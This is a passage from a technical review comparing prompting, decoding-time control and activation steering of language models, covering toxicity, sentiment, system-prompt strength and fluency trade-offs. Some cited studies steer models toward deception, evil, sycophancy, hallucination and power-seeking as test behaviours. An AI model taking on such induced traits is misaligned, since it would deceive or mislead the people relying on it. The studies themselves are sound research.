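The table gives results for the 1,000 most toxic prompts in a standard dataset. Toxicity is the average score from an automatic classifier, and perplexity is computed with GPT-3.

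| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| OPT alone | 0.375 | 62.9 |
| Prompt asking for non-toxic text | 0.441 | 66.3 |
| PREADD, strength −0.5 | 0.329 | 61.0 |
| PREADD, strength −1 | 0.299 | 69.1 |
| PREADD, strength −3 | 0.236 | 96.6 |
| PREADD, strength −5 | 0.213 | 198.4 |

The written request made the text more toxic. PREADD at a strength of −0.5 lowered both toxicity and perplexity, but fluency got progressively worse at stronger settings. FUDGE reached a toxicity of 0.355. Its perplexity of 26.6 can't be compared with those of the other methods, because FUDGE sampled from the 100 most likely tokens and the others sampled from the whole vocabulary.

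Human raters labelled 400 continuations from OPT alone and 400 from PREADD at −1. They called 56.0% of OPT's continuations toxic, compared with 43.8% of PREADD's. They called 61.5% of OPT's fluent, compared with 56.5% of PREADD's, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier test with 100 pairs, raters found OPT's text more fluent 41% of the time and PREADD's 32%. Pei and colleagues abandoned that design because it penalised PREADD for slight differences, but such differences matter when measuring how much control reduces fluency.

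Negation also backfired in a test of gender stereotypes. In sentences about a farmer, OPT gave female pronouns a probability of 20.5%. Prompting it with a statement that the text contained no stereotypes lowered this to 7.8%, while PREADD raised it to 43.5%. With another model, GPT-J, the prompt reduced average bias slightly, but less than PREADD did.

For sentiment control, PREADD steers towards the prefix with a strength of 2. In the test, the model had to write negative continuations of the first 32 tokens of positive film reviews.

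| Strength | Negative continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 52.5 |
| 1 | 41.2% | 56.0 |
| 1.5 | 54.3% | 64.7 |
| 2 | 63.1% | 68.4 |
| 3 | 46.6% | 88.3 |
| 5 | 47.8% | 194.4 |

Increasing PREADD's strength up to 2 improves control but reduces fluency, and increasing it further reduces both. Pei and colleagues report that strengths above about 2.5 tend to produce degenerate text because they can greatly raise the scores of nonsensical tokens, such as "happy" in the soup example.

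Strength 1 should be identical to plain prompting, but the paper reports a success rate of 41.2% for strength 1 and 30.7% for plain prompting in its main comparison. Amplifying the prompt therefore added between 22 and 32 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

### Classifier-free guidance for text

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) takes the same formula from image generation. Image models need special training to work both with and without a prompt, but a language model can already do both because the prompt can be left out.

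The method can also replace the empty context with a negative prompt, which describes what the output should move away from. Sanchez and colleagues tested this on GPT4All, a chatbot that often failed to follow its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). They used the default system prompt as the negative prompt and contrasted it with an edited version, such as one asking for a sad reply. When asked to explain the Cambridge Analytica scandal enthusiastically, GPT4All gave a neutral summary under ordinary sampling, but at strength 5 its reply began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

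The human study used 25 system prompts, 46 user questions and guidance strengths from 1 to 6. At strength 3, people judged that the guided reply followed the system prompt better 75% of the time and answered the user's question better 52% of the time, which is close to chance. From strength 4 upward, answers to the user's question got worse. The study collected 611 votes, only about 100 per strength, and participants did not rate fluency.

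Code is a stricter test because a program either passes its tests or fails. With a 350-million-parameter code model, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 11.0% at guidance strength 1 to 11.8% at 1.1, then fell to 8.6% at 2. Even at 1.1, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts fell from 22.0% to 20.1%, because guidance made the attempts more alike and they covered fewer solutions. On arithmetic problems, strong guidance kept answers in the right format but made them less accurate.

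Sanchez and colleagues also found that guidance lowered the average entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model's next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7. Perplexity may not reveal this loss of variety.

Another analysis shows which tokens the prompt boosts most. For the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", these tokens were often sensible, such as "swoop" and "circled" after "It". But after "then flew", the token with the largest increase was "ukong", a fragment of a word. At moderate strength the model still wrote "over", because "ukong" was so unlikely to begin with. At a high enough strength, that low initial probability would no longer keep the model from choosing "ukong".

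### Setting the strength of a system prompt

Instruction-tuned models follow system prompts much better than GPT4All did, but tend to drift back to being helpful and knowledgeable. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model that plays a six-year-old and still states the melting point of iron exactly. Their method contrasts the desired system prompt with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant":

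z = z_system + α(z_system − z_default)

Here α = 0 means plain prompting, so α values of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to strengths 1, 2 and 3 in the earlier formula. The table uses those strengths and shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows format and length instructions | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| Refuses questions outside its assigned field | 17.9% | 60.6% | 80.7% |
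| Answers questions within that field | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |
| Maths accuracy as a weak student (lower is better) | 43.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Maths accuracy as a strong student | 83.5% | 75.5% | 65.5% |

All five models tested followed format instructions better at strength 2 than with plain prompting, by 1.1 to 8.5 points. At strength 3, four of the five did worse than with plain prompting. The method also reduced the effect of prompt wording on accuracy. Across five phrasings of the same instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% with plain prompting and from 65.0% to 68.6% at strength 2.

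Dong and colleagues call the strong student's falling accuracy a "steering tax". They advise starting with a strength between 1.5 and 2 on the scale used here and raising it only if the output still doesn't follow the prompt. Behavior that conflicts with the model's training, such as refusing to help, usually needs a higher strength than formatting does.

The paper says that models kept answering legitimate questions as strength rose, but the table shows that Llama answered fewer of them. A more specific contrast, in which the second prompt described an overly helpful assistant that answers everything, worked better. With it, Llama at strength 4 refused 62.8% of outside questions and still answered 96.2% of legitimate ones. It refused slightly more outside questions than with the default contrast at strength 2, and far fewer legitimate ones. However, it refused only 4.8% of outside questions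 designed to trick it, compared with 15.4% with the default contrast.

None of these tests measured fluency directly, through either perplexity or ratings. Dong and colleagues suggest that too much steering makes text less coherent, which could explain the worse formatting at strength 3. The method also roughly doubles the computation because the model has to process both contexts.

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2024) extends the idea to several goals at once. The method uses a pair of opposing prompts for each goal, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and lets the user weight the pairs during generation.

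### Written and learned prefixes in long texts

The two contrasted prompts can also be learned vectors. Air-Decoding builds its discriminator from two learned prefixes, one for positive text and one for negative text. *DTPA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced these prefixes with short written phrases, such as "Very positive:" and "Very negative:", and kept the rest of the method and GPT-2 Medium as the base model.

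| Task | Written prefix | Perplexity | Learned prefix | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy | 97.4% | 29.7 | 96.8% | 26.7 |
| Topic accuracy | 80.3% | 31.6 | 97.2% | 31.2 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 26.3 | 50.5 | 18.5 | 49.3 |

Two words controlled sentiment as well as a trained prefix did, but trained prefixes were clearly better for topics and toxicity, with almost the same perplexity. On the same 15 openings, the plain prompt in Qian and colleagues' study produced the right sentiment only about 73% of the time. The studies used different classifiers and sampling rules, but most of the gap between the plain prompt and the two-word method probably comes from amplifying the contrast.

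The wording of the prefixes strongly affected accuracy. "A positive text:" and its negative counterpart reached 89.6%, and adding "very" raised this to 97.2%. For topics, however, adding "very" lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 74.5%. Yang and colleagues chose the best phrases using the same tests that they report, which gives the written prefixes a small advantage.

The second finding was that control weakened as texts got longer. Most earlier tests stopped at 20 or 50 tokens. With learned prefixes, Air-Decoding's topic accuracy fell from 97.2% at 50 tokens to 91.8% at 128 and 87.0% at 256. Within the 256-token texts, accuracy was 93.2% in the first half and 85.8% in the second.

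The proposed cause is that the prefix's share of attention shrinks as the text grows. If attention were spread equally over all positions, a 20-vector prefix before a four-token opening would receive 27% of it after 50 generated tokens and 7% after 256. Measured attention fell in roughly this way for both written and learned prefixes.

DTPA counteracts the decline by multiplying the prefix's attention weights, before they are rescaled to sum to 1, by

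(l / l_prefix)^α

where l is the total length so far and l_prefix is the prefix's length. With α = 1/2 and a 20-vector prefix, the multiplier is 2 at a length of 80 and 4 at 320. For sentiment and topics, DTPA also boosts attention to the user's opening words when computing the base model's probabilities, to keep the text on its original subject.

At 256 tokens, DTPA kept sentiment accuracy at about 97%, compared with 92.5% for Air-Decoding, but perplexity rose from 23.4 to 34.1. Topic accuracy rose only from 87.0% to 89.1%, while perplexity rose from 22.9 to 33.0. Toxicity barely changed. Fading attention to the prefix therefore seems to explain much of the loss of control over sentiment but little of the loss over topic.

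In an ablation by Yang and colleagues, nearly all the increase in perplexity came from boosting the opening words, a step meant to protect the text's quality. In 50-token sentiment texts with written prefixes, perplexity was 29.7 without any boost, 29.6 when only the prefix was boosted, and 38.8 when only the opening words were. The topic results show the same pattern. This goes against their suggestion that fluency suffers because the prefix draws attention away from the context, although the ablation didn't cover longer texts.

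Too large an exponent makes the text less fluent. Raising α from 1/2 to 1 increased perplexity from 38.0 to 71.4 and slightly lowered sentiment accuracy.

### Do these methods escape the trade-off?

Methods that combine prompts with decoding-time control mostly let a user choose a point on the trade-off between attribute control and fluency. Raising PREADD's strength from 1 to 2 gives more control and less fluent text, just as raising the strength of a discriminator does. None of these papers compares prompt contrasts with methods such as DExperts at equal accuracy and under the same sampling rule, which would be necessary to show that prompt contrasts have a better trade-off.

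A little amplification can improve attribute control without hurting fluency. PREADD at −0.5 lowered both toxicity and perplexity, and *Commitment Before Realization* found that weak guidance made diffusion models more fluent. But the benefit can run out quickly as guidance gets stronger. When that paper required a text to include five keywords, the success rate rose from 32% without guidance to 65% at a weight of 0.5, but was 60% at a weight of 4, with much worse perplexity.

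Large strengths fail, as over-strong discriminators do, because the attribute estimate outweighs the base model's probabilities. Strength values aren't comparable between PREADD, which breaks down at about 2.5, and GeDi, which normally runs at 30. If a token is ten times as likely in one context as in the other, PREADD multiplies its odds against a neutral token by ten for each unit of strength. GeDi turns the same ratio into a class probability of 0.91, only 1.8 times a neutral token's 0.5.

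The remedy, as in DExperts, is to exclude unlikely tokens. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a threshold to classifier-free guidance that keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. *DoubtLess* (2026) shortens a model's written reasoning by contrasting a prompt for brevity with one for verbosity, and it allows only tokens in the large model's own nucleus.

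In the soup example, a threshold of one-tenth would remove "happy". At strength 5, the method would then choose "delicious" more than 99% of the time. The sentence would be grammatical, but nearly every soup would get the same description. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that failures in models that apply guidance to discrete tokens occur because large strengths amplify the outputs a model already favors. At strengths of 10 or more, those models produced either nonsense or text with very little variety. A threshold helps prevent nonsense, but varied text still requires a lower strength.

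## Written instructions against decoding-time methods on instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on requests paired with good replies. A base model only continues the text it receives, so asking for non-toxic text backfired with GPT-2 and OPT. An instruction-tuned model usually follows the request, so users can control attributes without a classifier or extra training.

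Newer base models still follow instructions poorly. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite news articles at one of three reading levels. Only 37% of the rewrites were at the right level, and guessing would give about 33%. The paper's method, SWAI, reached 85%. It counts tokens in labelled texts to find which are typical of each level. It then takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half most typical of the target level. This multiplies the odds of those tokens against the others by about 4.5.

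SWAI also lowered perplexity from 12.0 to 8.9 in that test. For politeness, it raised accuracy from 57% to 77% but also raised perplexity from 18.6 to 25.9. A written instruction would be much harder to beat on an instruction-tuned model, so these results don't show that SWAI would beat one there.

Research on truthfulness illustrates the higher starting point. One decoding-time method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 61.1% and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 76.1% without such a method, although the scoring was different.

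### ConGenBench

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, made an early comparison on models with 7 billion parameters, using part of ConGenBench, their collection of 17 task datasets. In the main tasks, a model had to continue an opening so that the text was, for example, positive or about world news. For the plain instruction, the researchers asked the model for this directly and did not try to improve the wording. Each method produced one text for each of 50 openings, or 20 for world news. Three crowd workers rated every text from 1 to 10 for the attribute and for fluency.

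The decoding-time methods included FUDGE, DExperts, Air-Decoding and NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding. For each candidate token, NeuroLogic quickly generates a likely continuation and scores it, so it doesn't need a classifier that can score unfinished text. The table gives the results for Mistral Instruct on three tasks.

| Method | World news | Sensational | Exciting | Fluency (world news) | Fluency (sensational) | Fluency (exciting) |
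|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 | 6.38 | 7.14 | 7.47 |
| Plain instruction | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 | 7.72 | 7.52 | 7.58 |
| Instruction with two examples | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 | 7.67 | 7.66 | 7.61 |
| FUDGE | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 | 7.27 | 7.35 | 7.54 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 | 7.34 | 7.50 | 7.38 |
| DExperts | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 | 6.40 | 7.12 | 7.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 6.97 | 6.49 | 6.72 | 7.11 | 6.77 | 6.76 |

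The plain instruction gave the strongest control and the most fluent text for world news. It also beat every decoding-time method on excitement. FUDGE almost matched it on sensationalism, but uncontrolled text was already nearly as sensational, so this task could show little difference between the methods.

For world news, DExperts scored 6.40 on fluency and uncontrolled text scored 6.38, so DExperts left fluency almost unchanged, while the instruction improved it. One likely reason is that an instruction-tuned model writes better when it has an instruction to follow, and the decoding-time methods seem to have been given only the opening text. Running FUDGE with an instruction would have tested this.

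The instruction also worked best for avoiding toxicity and producing positive sentiment. With Mistral Instruct, it scored 7.86 and 8.11 on these tasks, compared with 7.35 and 7.49 for FUDGE. FUDGE scored about the same on the base version of Mistral, at 7.38 and 7.63, so instruction tuning gave users a better alternative without making FUDGE work worse. For Falcon and MPT, the best prompts also gave more control than FUDGE and NeuroLogic did on the base versions.

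Air-Decoding had the best results in the GPT-2 tests in its own paper, but some of the worst in Ashok's comparison. On base Mistral, its text was less positive than uncontrolled text. Poor settings may explain this, since Ashok chose each method's settings by scoring only five sample outputs per option on the sentiment task. Ashok also tested each method at only one strength.

The samples are small, and the ratings fall in a narrow range. The instruction's lead of about 0.7 points on world news is fairly convincing, given an average standard deviation of 0.38, but many of the fluency differences are too small to rank the methods. Ashok and Póczos describe prompting as competitive with human performance, but Ashok wrote all the human texts. The published results include no learned prompts. The researchers tried prefix-tuning on sentiment but dropped it after poor results.

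Text can also score high on sentiment and fluency without making sense. Given the opening "And ignorance of them contributes", the instructed model continued "to the overall quality of life", which is positive and grammatical but praises ignorance. FUDGE's continuation blamed ignorance for corrupting people's manners, which makes sense but isn't positive.

### Word counts, sentence counts and keywords

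*From Instruction to Output* (2026), an overview of prompting, describes decoding-time control as useful for some word and length constraints but less flexible for tone or structure. The ConGenBench results only partly fit this description. The table shows how often Mistral Instruct met each requirement when continuing web text. Reranking means generating several texts without an instruction and keeping the one that best meets the requirement.

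| Requirement | Reranking | Plain instruction | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 words | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Exactly 5 words | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Exactly 10 words | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

NeuroLogic did best on requirements that ordinary text often meets anyway. Many continuations have two or three sentences, so looking ahead helps identify tokens that lead to that length. Hardly any have five words or fewer, so nearly every look-ahead fails and the scores barely help in choosing between tokens. With a written instruction, the model kept to a range of one to five words fairly well but usually missed an exact count.

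Results on four other sets of openings were similar, with some exceptions. When continuing short stories, the instruction was slightly better at writing exactly two sentences (0.80 against 0.76), and NeuroLogic was better at writing exactly ten words (0.29 against 0.12).

The part-of-speech tests are less trustworthy. No method ever passed the tests for exactly one noun or exactly two verbs, yet almost every text passed the test for no pronouns. A faulty checker that rarely recognised any part of speech would produce the same pattern.

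Both approaches have difficulty including required keywords. When Lorandi and Belz asked for texts containing four given words, Llama 2 70B Chat included all four 28% of the time with a plain instruction, and BOLT, the gradient-based method, did so 27% of the time. C-BART, a model trained to build sentences around keywords, always included all four, but its text scored lower for fluency than the chat model's.

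### Small controllers against larger chat models

Lorandi and Belz also compared Llama 2 70B Chat with GeDi, which steers the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. They measured fluency with SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

SLOR = [ln p(x) − ln p_u(x)] / length

Here p(x) is the text's probability under a scoring model, and p_u(x) is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens without context. Subtracting the second term avoids penalising a text for using rare words. Higher scores are better.

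| System | Right sentiment | SLOR | Right topic | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, plain instruction | 90.7% | 12.9 | 55.6% | 13.4 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 11.5 | 84.0% | 11.5 |

The two systems controlled sentiment about equally well. GeDi controlled topic far better but was less fluent on both tasks. Its advantage on topic may come partly from its training on labelled news articles, since all three topic classifiers were also trained on news. The base models differ too much for this to be a direct test of the two control methods, but the results do show that a small controlled model can match a much larger chat model on a narrow task, using about 9 GB of memory instead of 138 GB.

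The fluency results would have been very different if measured by perplexity instead of SLOR. On sentiment, Falcon 40B Instruct had a much worse perplexity than GeDi (1,911 compared with 99) but a better SLOR score. The two measures ranked the sentiment systems almost identically when the two chat models were excluded. Lorandi and Belz collected no human ratings, so it is unclear which measure better reflects how well the chat models' text reads.

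How well instructions work in dialogue also depends on the attribute. Shin and colleagues instructed Llama 2 7B to reply with a given emotion, and 76.3% of its replies had the right one. Director, which builds a classifier into the language model, reached 75.4% with the same model and nearly the same grammar score. When instructed to perform a dialogue act, such as asking a question or making a commitment, Llama 2 7B did so in only 40.1% of its replies. Director reached 71.0% with a chatbot of only 176 million parameters. FUDGE reached 41.1% with that chatbot, so Director's advantage does not extend to decoding-time methods in general.

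In *C3TG*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested control over several attributes of short stories at once. A prompt reached 89.5% accuracy at a perplexity of 5.4. PPLM reached 32.4% at 15.0, and Model Arithmetic, a newer method that combines the predictions of several models, reached 87.5% at 11.1. On a second story dataset, Model Arithmetic was more accurate than the prompt, 84.2% against 80.0%, but still had worse perplexity.

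C3TG, the paper's own method, scored 90.4% on the first dataset, slightly above the prompt. Its decoding stage, which averages the predictions of models trained on different attributes, scored 65.2% alone. The rest of the gain, including the small lead over the prompt, came from a second stage that also relies on prompting: classifiers find what is missing, and Llama 2 rewrites the story according to written instructions.

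### Where logit control beats a prompt

The clearest win for a decoding-time method on an instruction-tuned model comes from language teaching. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, wanted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to hold conversations in Japanese that beginners could follow. They trained a small classifier to predict a sentence's difficulty from its opening words and used it with FUDGE:

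new logits = λ · (classifier logits) + (1 − λ) · (model logits)

The control strength λ was 0.8 in the human study, and FUDGE considered only the model's 50 most likely tokens. The model also had a prompt explaining the tutoring scenario, so FUDGE supplemented written instructions instead of replacing them.

Six students each held a six-turn conversation with four versions of the tutor, without knowing which was which. The simple prompt described the student's level in a few words. The detailed prompt added a full description of the level, an example dialogue and 100 expressions the student knew. The reranking version generated five replies and chose the one with the easiest vocabulary.

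| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood | Naturalness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
| Reranking | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

A better prompt helped considerably, but FUDGE helped more. With prompts alone, the tutor's language drifted back towards a native speaker's level as the conversation went on. With FUDGE, which applies the classifier at every token, the replies stayed about equally easy throughout. Difficulty also depends on nearly every word in a reply, whereas one or two words can be enough to make a reply positive.

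Fluency fell only slightly at this strength. In simulated conversations, perplexity rose from 4.62 with the simple prompt to 5.13 with FUDGE. Jin and colleagues found that fluency fell sharply when λ went above 0.9, and they suspect that considering only 50 tokens prevented damage at lower values.

The study had only about 36 replies per method, and beginners are better at judging whether they understand a reply than whether its Japanese sounds natural. The automatic measures also gave conflicting results. A separate difficulty classifier rated the detailed prompt's replies closer to the target level than FUDGE's, but the share of unfamiliar words matched the students' reports better than the classifier's scores did.

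FUDGE needs the model's next-token probabilities, so Jin and colleagues couldn't use it with GPT-4. In the simulated conversations, choosing the easiest of five GPT-4 replies left 13.1% of words above the target level, compared with 13.3% for FUDGE with Qwen. A developer without access to those probabilities may therefore get similar control over vocabulary by generating several replies and picking the easiest.

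## Activation steering compared with prompting

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations during generation. The vector is computed once in advance, so applying it takes little more than an addition. PPLM also changes activations, but it computes a new gradient for every token. Since 2025, several studies have compared activation steering with written prompts on instruction-tuned models.

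### Making and adding a steering vector

The most common method, difference of means, starts with some texts that have the attribute and some that don't. The model reads them all, and the researcher records its activations at one layer. The steering vector is the average for the first group minus the average for the second:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

During generation, the method adds αv to each activation h at that layer, where α is the control strength. A negative α steers away from the attribute.

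Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two positive texts have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two negative texts have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 1), so their difference, v, is (3, 1). If a new text has the activation (2, 2), steering with a strength of 1 moves it to (5, 3), near the positive texts, but a strength of 5 moves it to (17, 7), far from all four examples.

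The second number in v could be an accident of which examples were chosen. If it corresponds to formality, and the positive examples happened to be slightly more formal, steering towards positive sentiment will also make the text more formal.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) count PPLM among the early methods that infer a new vector for each query, which makes these methods more expressive but harder to interpret.

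### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as "programming code contains syntactic errors". It tested the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 replies that included it, and the model under test supplied 72 ordinary replies. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and this instruction was placed before the user's request.

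The overall score is the harmonic mean of the judge model's scores for the concept (C), instruction-following (I) and fluency (F), each from 0 to 2:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a gibberish reply scores 0 even if it is full of the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, used five instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and reported results on five other instructions.

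The table shows the scores at layer 20 of each model and the average over all four combinations of model and layer. LoReFT and LoRA are fine-tuning methods that train a small number of extra parameters. ReFT-r1 trains a steering vector both to detect the concept and to produce it.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
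| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

Prompting beat every steering vector in all four settings. It improved by about 50% with the larger model, while difference-of-means steering averaged about 0.24 with both models.

A direction can identify a concept well and still steer the model poorly. Difference of means scored 0.942 at detecting whether a text contained the concept, slightly above a prompted judge at 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple linear classifier scored 0.940 at detection, but its direction scored only 0.098 for steering.

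Raising the steering strength lowered instruction-following for every steering method. In the earlier layers, the concept score also fell at high enough strengths. Of the steering methods, ReFT-r1 had the strongest concept expression at any given level of instruction-following, so training the vector improved the trade-off.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the test was unfair to sparse autoencoders because automatic descriptions of their features are often wrong. They matched features to people's tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B scored close to AxBench's LoRA result for several forums. It still scored below prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. Poor labels therefore explain part of the earlier failure, but Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.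 They also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some replies that clearly contained the concept.

### Traits, characters and public figures

Many of AxBench's concepts are narrow, and some amount to particular words. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviors, including double spacing, deception and imitating Marie Curie. They made difference-of-means vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from 200 examples per behavior, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. The table compares how strongly the replies showed the behavior with steering and with a prompt.

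| Behavior | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did as well as the prompt on the first two groups and much worse on the others. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate Curie.

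Steered replies were much less coherent than prompted ones, averaging 49.3 against about 88, and they often lost track of the question. But these averages cover all trials, and the experiments included steering strengths from 1 to 20. Coherence fell almost to zero at the highest strengths, while the behaviors usually peaked at low or moderate ones. If the average includes the highest strengths, 49.3 understates the coherence of steered text at a sensible strength.

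Heyman and Vandeputte avoided this problem by comparing methods at equal coherence. They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they set the steering strength so that steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones, difference-of-means vectors scored between 28.9 and 34.8 on the traits, while prompts scored between 71.6 and 95.7. Their study covers far fewer behaviors than the 50-behavior study, but it gives stronger evidence that a simple steering vector has a worse trade-off than a prompt.

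Bas and Novak also looked for ways to predict which vectors would work. The distance between the positive and negative averages did not predict success (correlation −0.045). Using more examples helped, because the resulting vectors could be applied at higher strengths before the text became incoherent.

### Leaving the usual range of activations

A common explanation for lost fluency is that steering produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, such as (17, 7) in the example above, so the later layers never learned to process them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Why Steering Works*.

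Preference and utility describe the probabilities of two answers to the same request, such as a positive and a negative review of a restaurant. Preference is the log-odds of the positive answer against the negative one. Utility is the log-odds that the model writes either of them, based on their combined probability. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the positive review from 0.06 to 0.009 and that of the negative review from 0.02 to 0.001. Preference rises because the odds in favor of the positive review go from 3 to 9, but utility falls because the combined probability drops from 0.08 to 0.01.

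The model assumes that activations for requests the base model handles well lie near a low-dimensional surface, called a manifold. It also assumes that later layers process an activation less reliably the farther it is from this surface. For a control strength *m*, reliability is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the activation is on or closest to the surface, and L and p determine how fast reliability falls. The two measures are then

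preference = (am + b) · D(m) + c

utility = d · D(m) + e

where *a* to *e* are constants. Only preference has a term that grows with *m*, because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering direction has almost no direct effect on utility.

The table uses m₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 1, a = 1 and d = 4, with the other constants at zero.

| Strength | Reliability | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.96 |
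| 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.40 |

Weak steering does almost no harm, moderate steering raises preference but lowers utility, and very strong steering lowers both. This is consistent with the rise and fall that Bas and Novak observed.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to measurements from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten sets of AxBench concepts, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. I don't think these close fits are strong evidence for the manifold, because the reliability formula has separate constants for positive and negative strengths. This gives the preference curve nine adjustable numbers, and a formula that flexible can fit many smooth curves. Utility is also an imperfect measure of quality, since it falls if the model switches to a different but equally good review.

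The experiments show that the trade-off isn't specific to steering vectors. Scaling up LoRA or direct changes to the weights produced curves of similar shape.

They then trained vectors to increase preference while keeping both answers probable. On Gemma, these vectors achieved a harmonic mean of 1.65, compared with 1.06 for difference of means. The test had no prompting baseline, and its ten concept sets seem unusually easy, because difference of means scored only 0.32 on the same model and layer in AxBench.

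### Steering as a change in word probabilities

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse a much simpler language model. Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after one from another concept. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly and turns an activation into logits in a single linear step.

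Under these assumptions, adding a difference-of-means vector changes the probability of a token *z* to

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

Here M(z) is the average log-probability of *z* after the positive example contexts minus its average after the negative ones. This is the DExperts formula, with two sets of example contexts in place of the expert and anti-expert. So in this simplified setting, activation steering and logit reweighting are the same operation and can fail in the same way.

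The earlier DExperts example illustrates the main result, since the probability of "shows" rose slightly and then fell as "good" became dominant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, and only those with the highest M keep rising. This suggests a useful middle range, in which many words related to the concept are likely but no single one dominates.

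They also calculate how steering affects the model's average loss when it predicts ordinary text. For small strengths, the loss rises by about

½ · α² · (average variance of M)

so doubling a small strength causes about four times as much damage. They conclude that steering always harms overall performance. But in their setting the unsteered model is already perfect, so any change to its predictions has to make them worse. Nor does a higher loss on ordinary text mean that steered text is less fluent. Perfect filtering for positive texts would raise this loss too, without making any text less grammatical.

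Real transformers also rescale their activations, which leads to a different kind of failure. At a high enough strength, the steering vector v outweighs everything else in the activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the next-token probabilities then approach a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt. When they steered models towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter".

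Tests on eleven language models mostly matched the predictions. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell, and the loss curved upwards and then levelled off. The share of texts that expressed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, but in some cases punctuation became the most likely output and the text degenerated. A practical way to choose the steering strength is to find the point at which text breaks down, then look below it for the strongest control that keeps the loss within a chosen limit.

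### Setting the strength for each token

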